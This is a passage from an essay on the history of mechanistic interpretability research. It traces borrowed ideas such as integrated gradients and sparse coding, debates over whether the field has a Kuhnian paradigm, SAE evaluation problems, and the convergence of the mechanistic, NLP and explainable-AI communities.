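Hanna and colleagues openly borrowed integrated gradients to repair edge attribution patching (EAP). Sundararajan and colleagues had shown in 2017 that a gradient can be zero even when the input made a difference. EAP still had this weakness when it appeared in 2023, but knowing the older literature allowed a quick repair in 2024.

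Polysemantic neurons took longer to address. According to Sharkey, Olah stressed in 2018 how much trouble they caused for the circuits programme, but researchers made little concrete progress for several years. In 2022 and 2023, they settled on a form of sparse coding, which neuroscientists had used since the 1990s. Sharkey blames this crisis on the field's failure to adopt ideas that neuroscientists already had.

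*Zoom In* is missing citations to older work, but any estimate of the years lost as a result is a guess. When a commenter asked what practical difference the history makes, Sharkey guessed that knowing more neuroscience would have saved the field some time, though not a huge amount. Casper also grants that Olah's colleagues discussed the older literature much more thoroughly in a 2022 paper.

It is even harder to show that researchers repeated failures out of ignorance. The best candidate is the random baseline, since automated scores for SAE latents had a weakness in 2025 similar to one that probe researchers had recognised by 2019. But Anthropic researchers compared SAEs on trained and random transformers in 2023, so at least some SAE developers knew about the test. Their reassuring result didn't carry over to larger models.

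Saphra and Wiegreffe have better evidence that arguments recur. In 2024, researchers proposed using interventions to validate SAE findings, much as others had proposed for probes in 2018 and 2021. But arguments also recur outside mechanistic research. Barez and colleagues observe that NLP researchers' 2019 dispute over whether attention maps explain a model echoed earlier discussions of saliency maps.

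### The dispute over a paradigm

A related argument is that mechanistic interpretability lacks a good paradigm, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for the concepts, methods and standards that researchers in a field share. The forum post *mech interp lacks good paradigms* uses an example from neuroscience. Engineers understand microprocessors at every level, but someone who studied one by disabling its parts would learn almost nothing about its structure. Activation patching could fail in the same way if researchers lack good concepts for interpreting the results.

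Sharkey replies to this kind of scepticism that the field has always had a paradigm, because it inherited nearly everything from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with simple networks. When mechanistic researchers look for the inputs that most excite a neuron, they are doing what Hubel and Wiesel did with brain cells in 1959. Ablation resembles experiments in which neuroscientists burn or cool parts of a brain. The reply in effect concedes that the methods are old, and Sharkey even calls the inheritance unfortunate, since computational neuroscience hasn't made a huge amount of progress.

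One commenter doubted this account of the field's origins, arguing that many of the shared ideas date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped, and that almost every science learns about a system by strengthening or weakening parts of it. Sharkey concedes that someone who sees the field as a branch of machine learning could reasonably say it has no paradigm yet.

In Sharkey's view, the field entered a new crisis in 2025, after the Google DeepMind team reported disappointing results with SAEs. The post suggests splitting up a network's weights instead of its activations. Researchers would look for components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. A commenter rewrote part of this proposal with "activations" in place of "parameters" and asked why splitting up weights was so fundamentally different from splitting up activations.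 Sharkey answered that some resemblance was to be expected, since the method was meant to fix particular problems with SAEs, and that it didn't yet amount to a new paradigm.

Another commenter wrote that Olah had coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distance the field from methods with fundamental weaknesses, yet mechanistic methods "repeatedly fall prey to the exact same points of failure". The commenter was not surprised that SAE latents had failed and asked why Sharkey's history ignored research on explainable AI.

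Randomizing a transformer changed its SAE latents, though not their average scores, whereas randomization left some saliency maps almost unchanged, so "the exact same" is too strong. The complaint about the history is also only partly right, because Sharkey lists *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* among the early works of mechanistic interpretability. That 2013 paper introduced the saliency maps that Olah wanted to distinguish from circuits.

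### How far the communities have merged

Mechanistic and NLP researchers have grown much closer. In 2023, the BlackboxNLP workshop invited mechanistic researchers to a panel on the divide, where Nanda conceded that they weren't engaging with specialised NLP venues. In 2025, the workshop ran its competition on the MIB benchmark. Saphra, who described the split in 2024, co-authored the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which reports that scattered research communities have increasingly converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability". The survey traces the subject back to work from the 1980s, long before anyone used the name.

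At another workshop, methods that examine a model's internals seem to be replacing post-hoc attribution rather than merging with it. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) reports that TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language technology, had 11 papers on explainability in 2026, up from two the year before. Methods that examine internals drove the increase, while the workshop's papers from 2021 and 2022 relied on post-hoc attribution.

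Some established researchers in explainable AI now regard mechanistic work as part of their field. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin and Lakkaraju, list it among the post-hoc methods. The most common topic in their sample of conference papers was concept-based explanation, at 31%, a category in which they included SAEs.

The wider academic literature contains far more work on explainable AI than on mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and found 1,963 publications from 2024 for "explainable artificial intelligence" and 23 for "mechanistic interpretability". They warn that such searches miss mechanistic work that appeared only on forums or never used the term. Even after a large correction, explainable AI would still be far larger, so many of its researchers probably have little contact with mechanistic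 work.

The techniques of mechanistic interpretability and explainable AI have mixed more than their research communities have. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the communities working on input, data and component attribution were still largely isolated and used different terms for similar concepts. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that attribution overlaps with mechanistic methods when researchers apply it to a network's internals, but they treat SHAP, LIME and saliency maps as a separate approach and don't cover them in depth.
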